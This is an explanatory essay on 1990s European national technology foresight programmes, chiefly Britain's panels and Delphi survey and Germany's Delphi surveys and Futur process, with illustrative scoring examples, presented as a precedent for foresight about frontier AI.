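# European technology foresight in the 1990s as a precedent for AI foresight

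## What was technology foresight, and why did European governments take it up?

Technology foresight is an organised process in which many people consider long-term developments in science and technology to inform present decisions. In the 1990s European governments ran it on a national scale. Thousands of scientists, engineers, managers and officials filled in questionnaires or sat on panels about which research would matter in ten to thirty years, and ministries hoped to use the answers to divide up public research money. The question is whether these exercises changed what governments did, and whether something similar could now influence the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

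The people who organised technology foresight in the 1990s faced problems similar to those of anyone advising on AI today, even though a grant for catalysis research in 1995 has little in common with a decision to release an AI model. In both cases, a fairly small number of specialists understand the technology, many of them have a stake in the advice they give, and decisions have consequences long before anyone can check the forecasts behind them. The older exercises are also finished, and evaluators have examined what the spending achieved, which nobody can yet do for most work on the future of AI. One important difference is that a research ministry in 1993 controlled at least part of the budget it wanted advice on, while private companies make most decisions about frontier AI. If foresight had little effect even where the body that commissioned it controlled the budget, that is a bad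 sign for foresight aimed at companies. If it did have an effect, it matters whether that control was the reason.

### Foresight, forecasts and the Delphi survey

A forecast states what will happen by a given date, or how probable it is. "Fusion plants will supply electricity by 2040" is a forecast, and in 2040 people will be able to check it. People who do foresight start from the premise that many futures are possible, depending on what people do or fail to do now, and that only one of them will happen, according to *Development and Perspectives of Foresight in Germany* by Cuhls, a researcher at the Fraunhofer institute that ran much of the German work. In practice, forecasting and foresight overlap more than practitioners like to admit. Forecasts make up much of the raw material of foresight, and the Japanese government called its own foresight exercises, which several European countries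 copied, "technology forecast surveys".

Planning comes after foresight. It assigns money and tasks, and foresight is at most one of its inputs. Cuhls notes that German officials had political reasons to insist on this distinction, because the public had just watched the East German command economy collapse and was suspicious of anything resembling it.

Technology assessment is more closely related to foresight. Its practitioners try to anticipate a technology's effects, especially harmful ones, so that society does not have to learn about them by trial and error. The best-known example was the Office of Technology Assessment, which served the US Congress from 1972 until Congress defunded it in 1995. Van Zwanenberg, Ely and Stirling, in *Emerging Technologies and Opportunities for International Science and Technology Foresight*, describe foresight as a way to open up new possibilities and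 guide investment, and assessment as a way to select or modify developments. They add that foresight had closer ties from the start to the firms and laboratories that innovate. The two overlap on questions such as which safeguards a powerful AI model needs before release.

Most people associate foresight with the Delphi survey, an anonymous expert questionnaire with two or more rounds, in which respondents see the earlier results and may revise their answers. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed it after the Second World War. *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology* (Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues, 1994) reports that in their first experiment, in 1948, they tried to predict the winners of horse races, and that no record survives of how well it went.

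One item from the British survey of the 1990s shows how the method works. *Science Shaping the Future?* (Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, 1997) cites the statement that systems for recognising continuous handwriting would get more than 99 per cent of words right. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people give a date for this in the first round. The median is 2005, and the middle fifty answers run from 2001 to 2012. An engineer who answered 2015 then receives the questionnaire again, with that spread printed beside the item. She can move her date closer to the median, or keep it because she knows of a difficulty with joined-up script that the others have overlooked. After the second round, the median is still 2005, but the middle fifty answers run from 2003 to 2008. The organisers publish the date and the narrower range, along with respondents' views on the development's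 importance and the obstacles to it.

The range of answers may narrow because respondents conform, not because they become more certain. Kuwahara and colleagues, who ran the Japanese and German surveys and had every reason to defend them, read the research as showing that unsure respondents use the average as an anchor and that group pressure plays a decisive part in the convergence. In one experiment they describe, a group's estimates got worse after a particularly knowledgeable expert joined it. Specialists also tend to be too optimistic about their own subject, so the organisers have to recruit informed people from outside it. Some respondents may also take extreme positions deliberately to pull the average their way. Kuwahara and colleagues settled on two rounds because almost all the improvement in accuracy that researchers had found came between the first and the second. A Delphi result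 is therefore decent evidence of what a group of experts is prepared to agree on, but it is less clear how good it is as evidence about 2020.

### From Tokyo to London

Japan's Science and Technology Agency ran the first national survey of this kind in 1970–71, with 644 topics in five areas, and repeated it about every five years. The fifth, in 1991, had 1,149 topics in 16 areas, and 2,385 experts completed the second round. Each survey covered the next thirty years. A committee of 30 experts chose the areas, and 13 subcommittees of five to ten people, roughly a hundred in all, wrote the topics.

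*Living with foresight*, in Physics World, reports that more than two-thirds of the first Japanese survey's forecasts about telecommunications and about agriculture, forestry and fisheries came true, but only a quarter of those about energy and the life sciences. Ben Martin and John Irvine, who studied the surveys at the University of Sussex, thought this hardly mattered, since Japanese users wanted a sense of gradual trends and benefited from having to think about them at regular intervals. Users' answers only partly support this view. When the organisers questioned buyers of the fourth survey report in 1990, 76 per cent of the 247 who replied had used the forecast dates, more than had used anything else in the report. About 73 per cent called the information at least somewhat useful, although people who had bought the report were likely to view it favourably.

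The Japanese surveys also had no client, meaning a person or body expected to act on the results. Kuwahara and colleagues write that the agency wanted an overview for state planners and industry, and did not tie the survey to any particular policy. Ministries and firms could use whichever results they liked.

Irvine and Martin brought the idea to Britain. In 1984 they reviewed foreign exercises for the Advisory Council for Applied Research and Development (ACARD), the government's main advisory body on technology, and published the review as *Foresight in Science: Picking the Winners*. They chose the word "foresight" as a counterpart to "hindsight", which earlier researchers had used for studies tracing finished technologies back to their scientific origins. In 1986 ACARD set out a plan for a national exercise to identify the areas of science most likely to bring economic benefit. According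 to Luke Georghiou and Michael Keenan, who later evaluated the British programme and wrote about it in workshop proceedings from the United Nations' industrial development agency, UNIDO, ACARD sensed that the government was wary of industrial policy. It therefore proposed that industry should run the exercise without the state, but industry did not take up the proposal.

Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows that part of ACARD's idea survived. In February 1987 Lord Sherfield, who chaired the House of Lords inquiry into civil research, told the House that the government was still considering, with the help of consultants, how to control such a process (Hansard, 1987). That July the prime minister announced in a written answer a new Centre for Exploitation of Science and Technology, whose work would feed into an annual assessment of research opportunities (Hansard, 1987). Some departments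 and research councils also tried smaller exercises of their own. The national consultation did not take place until the government revived the idea in the 1990s.

### How governments had chosen before

In the 1960s governments selected promising sectors and large companies and backed them with public money, an approach later called "picking winners". The main objection was that officials could not see far enough ahead to plan technology well. Havas, Schartinger and Weber (2010), in *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making*, date the move away from this approach to the late 1970s, when policy turned towards general conditions that favour innovation. They find that governments in the 1990s were still very reluctant to select technologies from the top down.

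That reluctance left a practical problem, because a public research budget always favours some fields over others, even if nobody admits to choosing. In West Germany during the 1980s, the federal research ministry supported basic research in large facilities on the recommendation of scientific advisory committees. It also paid for technology in sectors where the state was the buyer, such as nuclear energy and aerospace. In Britain, each government department decided on its own research. Since 1971, departments had in principle acted as customers, specifying the research they wanted and paying a contractor to do it, while separate research councils funded academic science. Lord Sherfield's committee found the same fragmentation in one field after another.

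ACARD was supposed to look across these divisions. Its members were senior research managers from industry and government, led by the head of Rolls-Royce, and since the late 1970s they had tried and failed to rank the country's research programmes. A former chairman explained to the journalist David Fishlock that whenever the council considered cutting a programme, some member defended it and the others changed their minds (Fishlock, in *Panel To Rank U.K. Priorities*).

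Arrangements like these are understandably called "elitist", however knowledgeable the advisers were, because a few people who already had influence with government advised on programmes in which some of them had an interest, and did so largely in private. ACARD's comments on the government's annual review of research spending were confidential. Ministers would not acknowledge that a cabinet committee on science and technology existed, so Lord Sherfield had to infer its existence from the evidence to his inquiry. He called the secrecy "bureaucratic mumbo jumbo". According to Georghiou and Keenan in the UNIDO proceedings, the managers of the later British programme were determined that a small group should not decide its results.

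Foresight was meant to answer both complaints. Priorities would come from thousands of people who knew the work, so ministers would not have to guess and a closed committee would not decide. William Stewart, the government's chief scientific adviser and the programme's architect, asked, "Who better to decide what should be done than the practitioners themselves?" (Stewart (1996), in *One, two, three*). But practitioners also have programmes to defend, and consulting ten thousand of them instead of a dozen brings in more of these interests. The ambition to pick winners also persisted. It was in Irvine and Martin's subtitle, and in 1997 the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology found that many people still thought foresight should pick winners.

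### Why the early 1990s

The most immediate reason was money. Reunification left Germany with severe budget restraints, which, together with faster technological change and the globalisation of markets, led a research ministry that had shown little interest in foresight to reconsider. Cuhls describes a search for longer-term strategies that would make better use of limited resources. British ministers argued that their country, which did about 5 per cent of the world's research, could not hope to lead in every field, and Stewart pointed to growing competition from the United States, Japan and the newer Asian economies. These arguments reflected a worry, which officials came to call the "European paradox", that European companies failed to make money from the excellent science European laboratories produced. Economists could also justify state action. If firms look only a few years ahead,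 they will invest too little in research that pays off later, and a government may have to persuade them to take a longer view.

Britain also had a bureaucratic reason. After the 1992 election the government created an Office of Science and Technology to coordinate public research, but other ministries kept about three-quarters of the government's research spending. The new office needed a way to find out what those ministries were doing and to draw them in a common direction. Foresight became the centrepiece of the UK Government's May 1993 policy statement, *Realising our potential*.

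German officials moved first and borrowed most directly from Japan. For their 1993 Delphi survey, they had the Japanese questionnaire translated almost whole, dropping three topics and replacing references to Tokyo Bay with the Rhine. This let them compare the two countries item by item, but it meant asking German experts questions that Japanese committees had thought important. The German survey also had far fewer respondents. In the second round, 857 Germans replied, and only 29 of them answered the questions on space, compared with 248 in Japan.

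Other governments followed with their own mix of surveys and panels. A panel is a group of about fifteen to twenty people who assess one sector or theme and write recommendations.

| Country | Dates | Method | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1991–98, four exercises | Study of critical technologies, then three Delphi surveys | Find long-term perspectives for research policy and make better use of limited funds |
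| Netherlands | 1992–96 | Steering committee that commissioned studies of separate research fields | Advise on research priorities in the light of society's needs |
| United Kingdom | 1993–99, first cycle | 15 panels, Delphi survey, regional workshops | Connect science with industry and inform priorities for public research spending |
| France | 1993–95 | Delphi survey based on the Japanese one; separate expert list of key technologies | Gather expert opinion on future technology and identify technologies important to French industry |
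| Austria | 1996–98 | Delphi surveys on technology and on society | Find niches in which Austria could lead |
| Hungary | 1997–99 | Seven panels, scenarios, Delphi survey | Improve quality of life and long-term competitiveness after the move to a market economy |
| Ireland | 1998–99 | Eight panels | Guide investment in science and technology for future competitiveness |
| Sweden | 1998–2000 | Eight panels, no Delphi survey | Encourage long-term thinking in companies and public bodies |

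How many of these count as foresight depends on how strictly the term is defined. Researchers at the University of Manchester reserved it for exercises that not only gather views of the future but also build networks among the people able to bring about change. *Foresight Somewhere in the Expanse between Futures and Technology Assessment* judges that few exercises have met that standard. It also mentions that some organisations renamed existing activities "foresight" to share in the attention and the money.

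The differences in stated aims matter more than the methods. A government that wants to encourage long-term thinking can claim success without redirecting any spending. The British government's aim was easier to check because it intended the results to guide spending by the research councils and universities. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology thought this focus unusual by international standards, and reported that some critics believed the programme had the wrong target.

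## How did the British programme turn expert opinion into research priorities?

In 1992 the new Office of Science and Technology needed a list of priorities to guide research spending, but nobody there knew how to make one. A working group of officials from several ministries wanted to list the "generic technologies" that mattered most to Britain, meaning technologies with uses in many industries, such as sensors or new materials. Georghiou and Keenan write in the UNIDO proceedings that they saw no document explaining what the list was for, although officials told them they had hoped it would guide government spending.

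Georghiou and Keenan are the best sources on how the programme worked, but they are not neutral. Georghiou led the University of Manchester team that ran its surveys, and Keenan worked at the same institute. Their criticism of the programme deserves more trust than their praise, because it is partly criticism of their own colleagues' design.

### From a pilot study to fifteen panels

The officials hired the Manchester institute, known as PREST, and the firm PA Consulting to find a method. The consultants recommended a Delphi survey, with experts found through co-nomination, in which people name other experts. They tested the method in the autumn of 1992, and their plan changed little after that. The White Paper of May 1993 made the programme government policy and added the aims of connecting scientists with industry and encouraging people to think further ahead. In September the government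 appointed a Steering Group under Stewart, and that autumn the office presented its plans at public workshops. Some participants had doubts about the Delphi survey, but the managers did not think these doubts were serious enough to reconsider.

The Steering Group then had to decide how to divide the economy among panels. In January 1994 the minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that the group would meet on 11 February to settle its advice on the panels (Hansard, 1994). By 24 March the government had decided on fifteen, each looking 10 to 20 years ahead (Hansard, 1994). After much debate about whether each panel should cover a field of science or an industry, the group chose a mixture, with Materials alongside Retail and Distribution, Construction, and Leisure and Learning. It gave much weight to the wishes of other ministries, especially the Department of Trade and Industry, because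 a ministry would be more likely to act on a report from a panel whose subject it recognised as its own.

This made sense because those ministries controlled most of the money, but it disadvantaged topics that crossed the boundaries. In *Technology Foresight* (1995), the council of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, called the division arbitrary and complained that there had been no public debate about it. It named marine technology, space science and forensic science among the subjects that still needed attention. The panels soon wanted changes too. According to the Office of Science and Technology's *Foresight First Progress Report 1996* (1996), the office created a separate Marine Panel after the first phase, merged two panels on computing and communications, and split agriculture from the environment.

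Each panel had to identify which social, economic and market trends to expect, which research would best address them, and how public money could support that research. It could also comment on regulation, skills and education. Members had heard that this would take about one day a month. Nearly 300 people served unpaid while holding full-time jobs, and some chairmen ended up working every weekend. Ministers had promised results in time for the *Forward Look*, a government strategy document due in May 1995, which left the panels about nine months. Members received some basic training in the methods, and were already complaining about the workload at that stage.

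### Four rounds of consultation

In a 1995 letter to Times Higher Education, *Defining the tools for Foresight job*, Georghiou set out how the panels were supposed to consult. Each panel began with a "trends and issues" survey, in which about fifty selected experts named the trends, markets and technologies they thought most important. The Delphi survey, which the Office of Science and Technology made compulsory for every panel, came next. The panels also held regional workshops to discuss the Delphi topics, and approached relevant organisations and individuals directly.

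For the Delphi survey, each panel wrote statements about possible developments and chose the experts who would receive them. Some statements were easy to check later, but others were vague. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology quotes one about the "widespread use" of intelligent road crossings, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that had happened. Respondents also rated their own knowledge of each topic as "unfamiliar", "casually acquainted", "familiar", "knowledgeable" or "expert". The organisers printed everyone's answers on one line and the answers of those who rated themselves at least "familiar" on the line below.

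The survey drew 2,585 completed forms by the deadline. Across all the panels, an average of 57 people in the three higher categories of knowledge answered each topic. So although about 10,000 people took part in the programme in some way, each date rested on about fifty informed opinions. Gill (1995), a critic from the agriculture and environment panel, had put the number at 30 to 40 in *We must use the technology*. Georghiou called this wrong, but it was nearly right for Gill's own panel, where an average of 133 people answered each topic and 42 of them claimed to know the subject. Georghiou pointed out that 42 was still more than the number of panel members who knew about any given topic, since the panel had only 21 members.

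### Six criteria and a matrix

The panels then had to turn this material into priorities. The designers gave them six criteria, grouped into two scores. Attractiveness measured how much Britain would gain if a technology succeeded, and depended on economic and social needs and on scientific and technological opportunities. Feasibility measured how well placed Britain was to succeed. It depended on the ability of industry or other users to exploit the technology, the country's scientific strengths, the cost of the research and the time before the technology became available.

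*Priorities in Science & Technology Policy* (Gassler, Polt and colleagues, 2004) describes the intended procedure. Panel members collected candidate areas through consultation and brainstorming, then voted on each against the criteria. They plotted the results on a matrix with attractiveness on one axis and feasibility on the other. Areas that rated highly on both became the priorities.

An example with invented scores shows how much the matrix can settle. Suppose a panel is considering a blood test that detects several cancers early, a packaging plastic made from straw, and a sensor that warns when a bridge starts to crack. Members score each from 1 to 5, with higher scores always better, so a 5 for cost means the research is cheap and a 5 for time means the technology will arrive soon.

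| Criterion | Blood test | Straw plastic | Bridge sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic and social needs | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Scientific and technological opportunities | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| **Attractiveness (average)** | **5.0** | **4.0** | **3.0** |
| Potential to exploit | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Scientific and technological strengths | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Cost | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Time until available | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| **Feasibility (average)** | **2.0** | **4.0** | **4.5** |

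None of the three beats another on both axes, so the matrix cannot rank them by itself. If the panel can support only one, it has to decide how much weight to give attractiveness relative to feasibility. With 70 per cent of the weight on attractiveness, for example, the blood test scores 0.7 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 4.1.

| Weight of attractiveness and feasibility | Blood test | Straw plastic | Bridge sensor | First place |
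|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 3.50 | 4.00 | 3.75 | Straw plastic |
| 70% and 30% | 4.10 | 4.00 | 3.45 | Blood test |
| 30% and 70% | 2.90 | 4.00 | 4.05 | Bridge sensor |

Each technology comes first under one of the weightings, although nobody has changed their mind about any of them. The choice of weights depends on what public research money is for. Someone who thinks the state should take risks that companies avoid will favour the blood test, and someone who wants results within a few years will favour the sensor. More votes from engineers will not resolve that disagreement. A panel can also choose weights without noticing. Four of the six criteria concern feasibility, so averaging all six would give feasibility two-thirds of the weight, and the plastic and the sensor would tie.

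### What the panels did in practice

Few panels debated how to weight the criteria. Most paid only lip service to them, according to Georghiou and Keenan. Some used a simpler list of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, or a checklist of social, technological, economic, environmental and political factors and values. Others said their priorities were obvious because the people they consulted kept mentioning them. The Royal Society noted that no panel had ranked its final list and commended the panels for this, because it thought the evidence could support only broad guidance.

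Lack of time explains a good deal of this. The second-round Delphi results arrived after the panels had identified their priority areas, which defeated much of the purpose of a second round. The Royal Society found that panels had come under pressure to write conclusions before anyone had fully analysed the data, and that they did too little work on alternative scenarios. Senior members could not attend every meeting, so attendance kept changing. The Office of Science and Technology had spent £1.6 million on the exercise, but the Royal Society thought too little of it had gone on secretarial support for the panels, especially compared with publicity. Stewart later admitted that the programme was rushed, though he thought the participants' enthusiasm had carried it through.

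The panels also differed in how seriously they took the compulsory Delphi survey. Georghiou and Keenan looked closely at two panels. One of them, Health and Life Sciences, concentrated on its own consultation document. The panel asked people where they expected their fields to be in 10 to 20 years and what it would take to get there, and then asked for comments on ten hypotheses. Panel members picked several hundred recipients, and a paid consultant collated the replies. This left little time for the Delphi survey, and the panel wrote its survey statements in a single afternoon. The panel admitted that the statements were poor, and the survey results had little influence on its report.

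The Financial Services panel met four or five times to discuss its statements and wrote at least three drafts of them. It also held about a dozen "expert hearings", in which two or three members interviewed a senior figure in the industry, using the trends survey as a guide. The panel drew on these interviews to write its statements and made extensive use of the survey results, but members told Georghiou and Keenan that the Delphi had been cumbersome and that they would prefer a simpler survey next time. The panel had decided against regional workshops because the industry was concentrated in London and unused to them. Members later regretted this, when they discovered that hardly anyone in the industry had heard of the programme.

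The Royal Society concluded that the Delphi survey had proved "largely worthless to date" and had taken far more time and money than it was worth, and recommended abandoning it in that form. It thought the workshops had been far more useful, both for producing ideas and for bringing people together. The experience of the two panels suggests that this verdict on the survey was a little too harsh, since the panel that wrote its statements carefully could use the answers, unlike the one that spent only an afternoon on them. But two panels are limited evidence, and even the satisfied one wanted something simpler.

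Georghiou defended the survey in Times Higher Education by saying it had never been meant to determine the nation's research priorities, only to consult more people than a panel could meet. The usual alternative was what Americans call BOGSAT, for "Bunch Of Guys Sat Around A Table". He thought such exercises had rarely had any impact, because people without a seat at the table felt no commitment to the results. This is a good argument for wide consultation, but if panels chose their priorities before the second-round results arrived, and mostly ignored the criteria, then fifteen to twenty people around a table still made the final choice, even if they had listened to many others first. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reported that panel members themselves recognised that the process was somewhat subjective, and that the priorities depended on who was on the panel and how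 much time they had.

As complaints about the Delphi survey spread, officials played down its importance, and they did not put the results online in searchable form until 1998. The site attracted about 4,000 visits a week at first. By then, plans for a second cycle of foresight were well advanced, and that cycle, which began in 1999, had no Delphi survey (Rader, 2003, *Review and Analysis of National Foresight*).

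### From 360 recommendations to 27 themes

The panels published their reports in March and April 1995, with about 360 recommendations by the usual count. The programme as a whole probably made slightly more. A minister told Parliament that October that there were "some 400" in sixteen reports (Hansard, 1995), and the sixteenth report was presumably the Steering Group's own.

The recommendations varied widely in scale. The Materials panel wanted the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council to reserve 30 per cent of its funding for proposals involving two or more university departments, which is specific enough for an official to accept or reject. Technology Foresight's *Agriculture, Natural Resources and Environment*, a summary of that panel's work, lists as priorities both "alternative energy sources", which could occupy a whole ministry, and remote sensors for surveying, which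 might occupy a few laboratories. The programme's managers had encouraged panels to say who should do what, but some deliberately stayed general because they thought a broad recommendation could be taken up in more ways.

The lists did not all mean the same thing, either. The Health and Life Sciences panel named only the gaps, leaving out important fields that already had good support because it assumed that support would continue. A field's absence from its report therefore did not mean that the panel thought it unimportant.

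The Steering Group had to combine the panels' priorities into one national report. Officials had originally wanted a list of about twenty generic technologies, and most of the group's members were willing to provide one, though they were less happy about ranking the items. But by 1995 the officials and ministers had changed their minds. They suspected that such a list would look like every other country's, and that nobody would feel responsible for an item as general as "materials". They asked the group to choose a few "super-priorities" from the panels' priorities, specific enough for government and others to act on.

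The Steering Group refused to make the choice ministers wanted, saying that its members did not know enough to compare priorities from different sectors. Their objection was reasonable. To choose between a type of catalyst and a system for managing traffic, they would have needed scores that meant the same thing in both panels. Most panels had not used the common criteria, and their priorities varied so much in size that scores would have been hard to compare anyway. The shortcuts that let the panels meet their deadline had left the group without the information it needed to choose.

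The group went back to generic technologies and tried to apply the criteria itself, partly as an example to the panels. Times Higher Education obtained details of a preliminary "voting paper" from March 1995, which listed more than twenty technologies, including software engineering, optical technology and bioinformatics. Members had to rate the attractiveness of each over the next 15 to 20 years by choosing one of six statements, from "absolutely vital" to "do not know". They also voted on nearly twenty wider issues, such as long-term finance for innovation and copyright in new media. If this vote was meant as the example, it came too late, because the panels had finished their main work in February.

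The final report, published on 22 May 1995, named 27 generic areas of science and technology. Times Higher Education reported that the group had arranged its priorities under six strategic themes: materials, genetic engineering, production technology, a cleaner and more sustainable world, communications and computing, and new markets created by an ageing or otherwise changing population. Accounts differ on whether the group ranked the 27 areas. The Royal Society says the group clearly did, and objected because every specialist panel had declined to do so. Georghiou and Keenan write that the group plotted the areas on the matrix but then only sorted them into three categories by whether their importance was immediate or emerging. Both sources are probably describing the same three categories, but they disagree about whether sorting the areas this way amounts to ranking them.

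The 27 areas covered much of what British researchers were already doing. Design Week's *Showing little foresight* cites software applications, "smart" materials, and human factors in the workplace and home. A large university without research in all three would be hard to find. Gassler and colleagues, who include Keenan, judge that the areas were too broad to guide funding, and that the panels' original priorities were better suited to the purpose. Keenan (2003), in *Identifying emerging generic technologies at the national level*, concludes that people later ignored most of the generic themes, partly because the organisers had made decisions without thinking enough about the consequences.

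Yet being left off the programme's lists could harm a subject. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology found that nanotechnology was missing from them, and that this appeared to be a "fatal handicap" in competing for support. The office also warned that keeping funds tied to the original lists would fix the agenda as it stood in 1994.

### How accurate were the Delphi forecasts?

Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, compared the survey's expert estimates from three of the fifteen panels with what happened. The experts had expected about two-thirds of the statements to come true by 2004, but by 2006 only a fraction of them had.

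This is a poor result, even allowing for the difficulties of checking. A development that arrived in 2008 would count as a failure in 2006, so the comparison tests the dates more strictly than the underlying ideas. Whoever does the checking must also decide what words like "widespread" mean. The accuracy of Japan's first survey varied so much from field to field that results from three British panels are weak evidence about the other twelve.

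Fye (2013) studied technology forecasts made with many different methods and found that they were more accurate when they covered shorter periods or used quantitative methods. The British survey was at a disadvantage on both counts because it relied on expert judgement about developments up to twenty years away. Fye also found that methods based on asking experts produced the largest number of forecasts of events that eventually happened. Experts may be better at predicting what will happen than when, although a method that produces more forecasts will naturally produce more that come true.

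The British dates seem most likely to reflect specialists' usual optimism about their own subject, since the panels had chosen respondents for their expertise. Georghiou thought it reasonable to put more trust in answers from respondents who knew a topic well, but if familiarity makes people more optimistic, those respondents' dates may have been less accurate than the rest.

Errors like these can change priorities, because the time until a technology becomes available was one of the six criteria. In the invented example, if the panel's experts are too optimistic about the blood test and give it 4 for time instead of 1, its feasibility rises from 2.0 to 2.75. With equal weights, its total rises from 3.50 to 3.88, which puts it ahead of the bridge sensor. These errors probably had little effect in 1995, since most panels used neither the criteria nor the second-round dates.

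## Did the programmes move technology policy beyond a small elite?

A government can seek wider advice by consulting more experts, different kinds of experts, or non-experts. It can do one without the others, as a survey of ten thousand chemists would reach many people in a single profession. The British programme of 1994–95 aimed to consult more experts and bring industry together with universities. It did both, but hardly tried to reach the public. The second British round and a German programme called Futur tried to go further.

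### How Britain found its experts

The British managers did not want to rely on government's usual advisers, so they used co-nomination, in which organisers ask a first group of people to name others who know the field, then ask those others the same question, and so on. According to Georghiou and Keenan in the UNIDO proceedings, this produced 6,000 names, many unknown in policy circles. Some members of the Steering Group complained that it had missed important people. The managers had always planned to add names from other sources, mostly research councils and government departments, and these brought the pool to about 10,000.

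Roughly four in ten names came from outside the co-nomination exercise, largely from bodies that already ran public research. Co-nomination also finds people whom others in the field know and respect, so a well-informed person outside that network will probably never receive a letter.

Being in the pool meant only that someone might get a questionnaire or a workshop invitation. The panels chose the priorities, and their nearly 300 members were equal to about 3 per cent of the pool. Most members came from industry, alongside some academics and officials, and the typical chairman was the research director of a large company. The only reason the managers seriously considered paying members was to attract small firms. Large companies lent their staff because they expected something in return. Georghiou and Keenan mention the theory that firms had come to depend on technology from outside and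 hoped to learn what their customers, suppliers and regulators were planning.

This was still a big change from the closed council that had tried to rank research programmes in the 1980s. Georghiou and Keenan call it a step change in the numbers consulted, but judge that the programme remained "very largely confined to a technical elite". They also think it focused too much on technical fixes and too little on regulation or social change. A panel of mostly engineers, for instance, might think of better traffic sensors before it thought of charging people to drive into town.

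### The second British round

In December 1998 the government announced that the next round would have "a broader focus than before" (Hansard, 1998). Ten panels would cover sectors of the economy and three would cover themes: the ageing population, crime prevention and the future of manufacturing. Ageing and crime are social problems, so those panels had to start from what people needed rather than from what laboratories could offer. Some sector panels changed in the same direction, such as Health and Life Sciences, which became Healthcare.

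According to Rader, the organisers chose panel members for breadth of view and drive rather than expertise. More than 500 people served on the panels and on task forces, small groups that the panels set up for particular issues and opened to outsiders. An online library of reports replaced the Delphi survey as the panels' common resource. There were also 160 workshops and seminars, and anyone could comment on drafts through a website that attracted about 46,500 visits a month.

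Panel membership had not widened much, though. In Hansard's *Foresight Round*, the trade and industry secretary, Patricia Hewitt, reported that industrialists had chaired eight of the 13 panels and that about half the members came from business. The organisers had tried to recruit company chairmen and chief executives instead of research directors because they wanted the results to reach company boards. This brought in people who knew about more than research but hardly made the panels less elite.

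Non-experts were involved mainly through projects for young people. One partner organisation wanted shadow panels of younger people. Young Foresight was a school course in design and technology that would cost about £6 million. Its organisers hoped it would also inform the main programme about the next generation's aspirations, but Böhle (2003) reports in *On Key Issues of Foresight* that this did not yet seem to be working.

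Broader panels did not necessarily take a longer view either. The panel on information, communications and media reported in December 2000, when newspapers and investors were preoccupied with electronic commerce. It wanted the government to adapt data protection law so that consumers could trade their attention and personal data much as they trade cash. Just over two years later, Rader thought most of the panel's recommendations were still valid but probably less urgent than it had believed, and took them as an example of how hard it is to escape the spirit of the time.

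The Office of Science and Technology ended the round early. Rader attributes this mainly to a change of chief scientist, but the programme already had problems. *DTI* (Enderby, 2001), a Royal Society letter about a government review of Foresight, shows that ministers were reconsidering the programme by April 2001. Miles, in *UK Foresight*, says the second round was less closely linked to innovation policy than the first. The science minister, Lord Sainsbury, said in Times Higher Education's *Public will join science forum* (2002) that the early projects had covered topics too big to produce useful conclusions.

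From 2002 the British programme took on single questions, beginning with flood defences and the brain's cognitive systems, and no longer consulted thousands of people at once. Twelve senior scientists, led by the chief scientific adviser David King, drew up a dozen ideas for further projects, and the government invited the public to respond to the list. The projects still mixed disciplines. King later said in the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Minutes of Evidence* that each took two years and involved at least 100 scientists, engineers and social scientists. Foresight (2020), the programme's own account, reports 28 major projects after the relaunch.

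### Futur and its lead visions

The German research ministry had also heard complaints that only experts took part in its surveys. It first responded in June 1999 by launching an internet discussion on two broad fields (mobility and communication; health and quality of life), which it expected interested people to join. The discussion failed because too few people knew about it, and Cuhls adds that the questions were poorly defined and the objectives unclear. The ministry started again in 2001 with a process centred on face-to-face meetings.

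The organisers again used co-nomination, and Niwa gives the figures in *Futur*. A consortium of institutes and firms named about 150 people, each of whom recommended four or five others. This brought in 314 participants, and a second round of nominations added 834. By May 2002 Futur had 1,462 participants, nearly 80 per cent of whom had come through nominations. Only 155 had put themselves forward, and 125 of those were in an outer circle that normally took part online, while the inner circle met in person.

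Futur involved far fewer people than the 7,000 contacted for the last German Delphi survey, but they were a more varied group. *Auf der Suche nach den Antworten von morgen* (Meister, Banthien and colleagues, 2001), written by staff of the firm that managed the process, defined an expert broadly enough to include practitioners, artists, writers about the future and journalists. About half the participants were academic or technical specialists, and half of those came from the humanities and social sciences, so scientists and engineers made up only about a quarter of the total. Men outnumbered women by about three to one. Including artists broadened the range of advisers, but an artist nominated by a professor is not a typical member of the public.

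The discussion began with society rather than technology. About 400 people attended one-day workshops on what society would be like in 2020, and suggested some 2,000 topics. The consortium grouped these into 21 packages, which about 300 people reworked at a conference. Participants then voted online, ministry officials and an advisory council gave their views, and the minister, Edelgard Bulmahn, chose twelve topics. Niwa reports that the participants, the officials and the council wanted almost the same topics, so the selection did not show whose opinion counted most.

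Smaller groups then narrowed down the topics with help from extra experts whom the ministry and the discussion leaders had requested. By the end of 2002, Futur had produced four "lead visions". A lead vision describes an important social problem of the future and the research needed to solve it, with a scenario that a layperson can follow. For example, a lead vision on personal health care could describe a patient in 2020 and what her treatment would require. That might include research on data protection and the training of nurses, as well as the genetic tests that a conventional programme might fund alone.

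Niwa traces three of the lead visions, on learning, life in a networked world, and individual health care, to the minister's list of twelve topics. According to Böhle, however, in December 2002 the ministry was about to adopt the fourth, "Understanding Thought Processes". Its title matches none of the twelve topics, so it is unclear how much it owed to the participants' votes.

The ministry later put all four lead visions into funding programmes and projects, according to IZT's *FUTUR*, a summary by one of the institutes in the consortium. The summary gives no funding amounts, so it is hard to tell how much of this was new research. Two further rounds, in 2004 and 2005, produced five more candidates, but the summary lists the ministry's decision on them as still open.

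A panel of international experts chaired by Georghiou evaluated Futur in autumn 2002. Cuhls and Georghiou (2004), in *Evaluating a participative foresight process*, call the method a modified peer review. Georghiou told a workshop in Berlin that December that Futur had broken "new ground in securing broad participation". That is praise for the process. Cuhls, whose institute belonged to the consortium, wrote that evaluation had so far dealt mainly with methods, and thought it was too early to say whether such a process could set priorities directly. A second international evaluation followed at the end of 2004, but the ministry released only a short summary.

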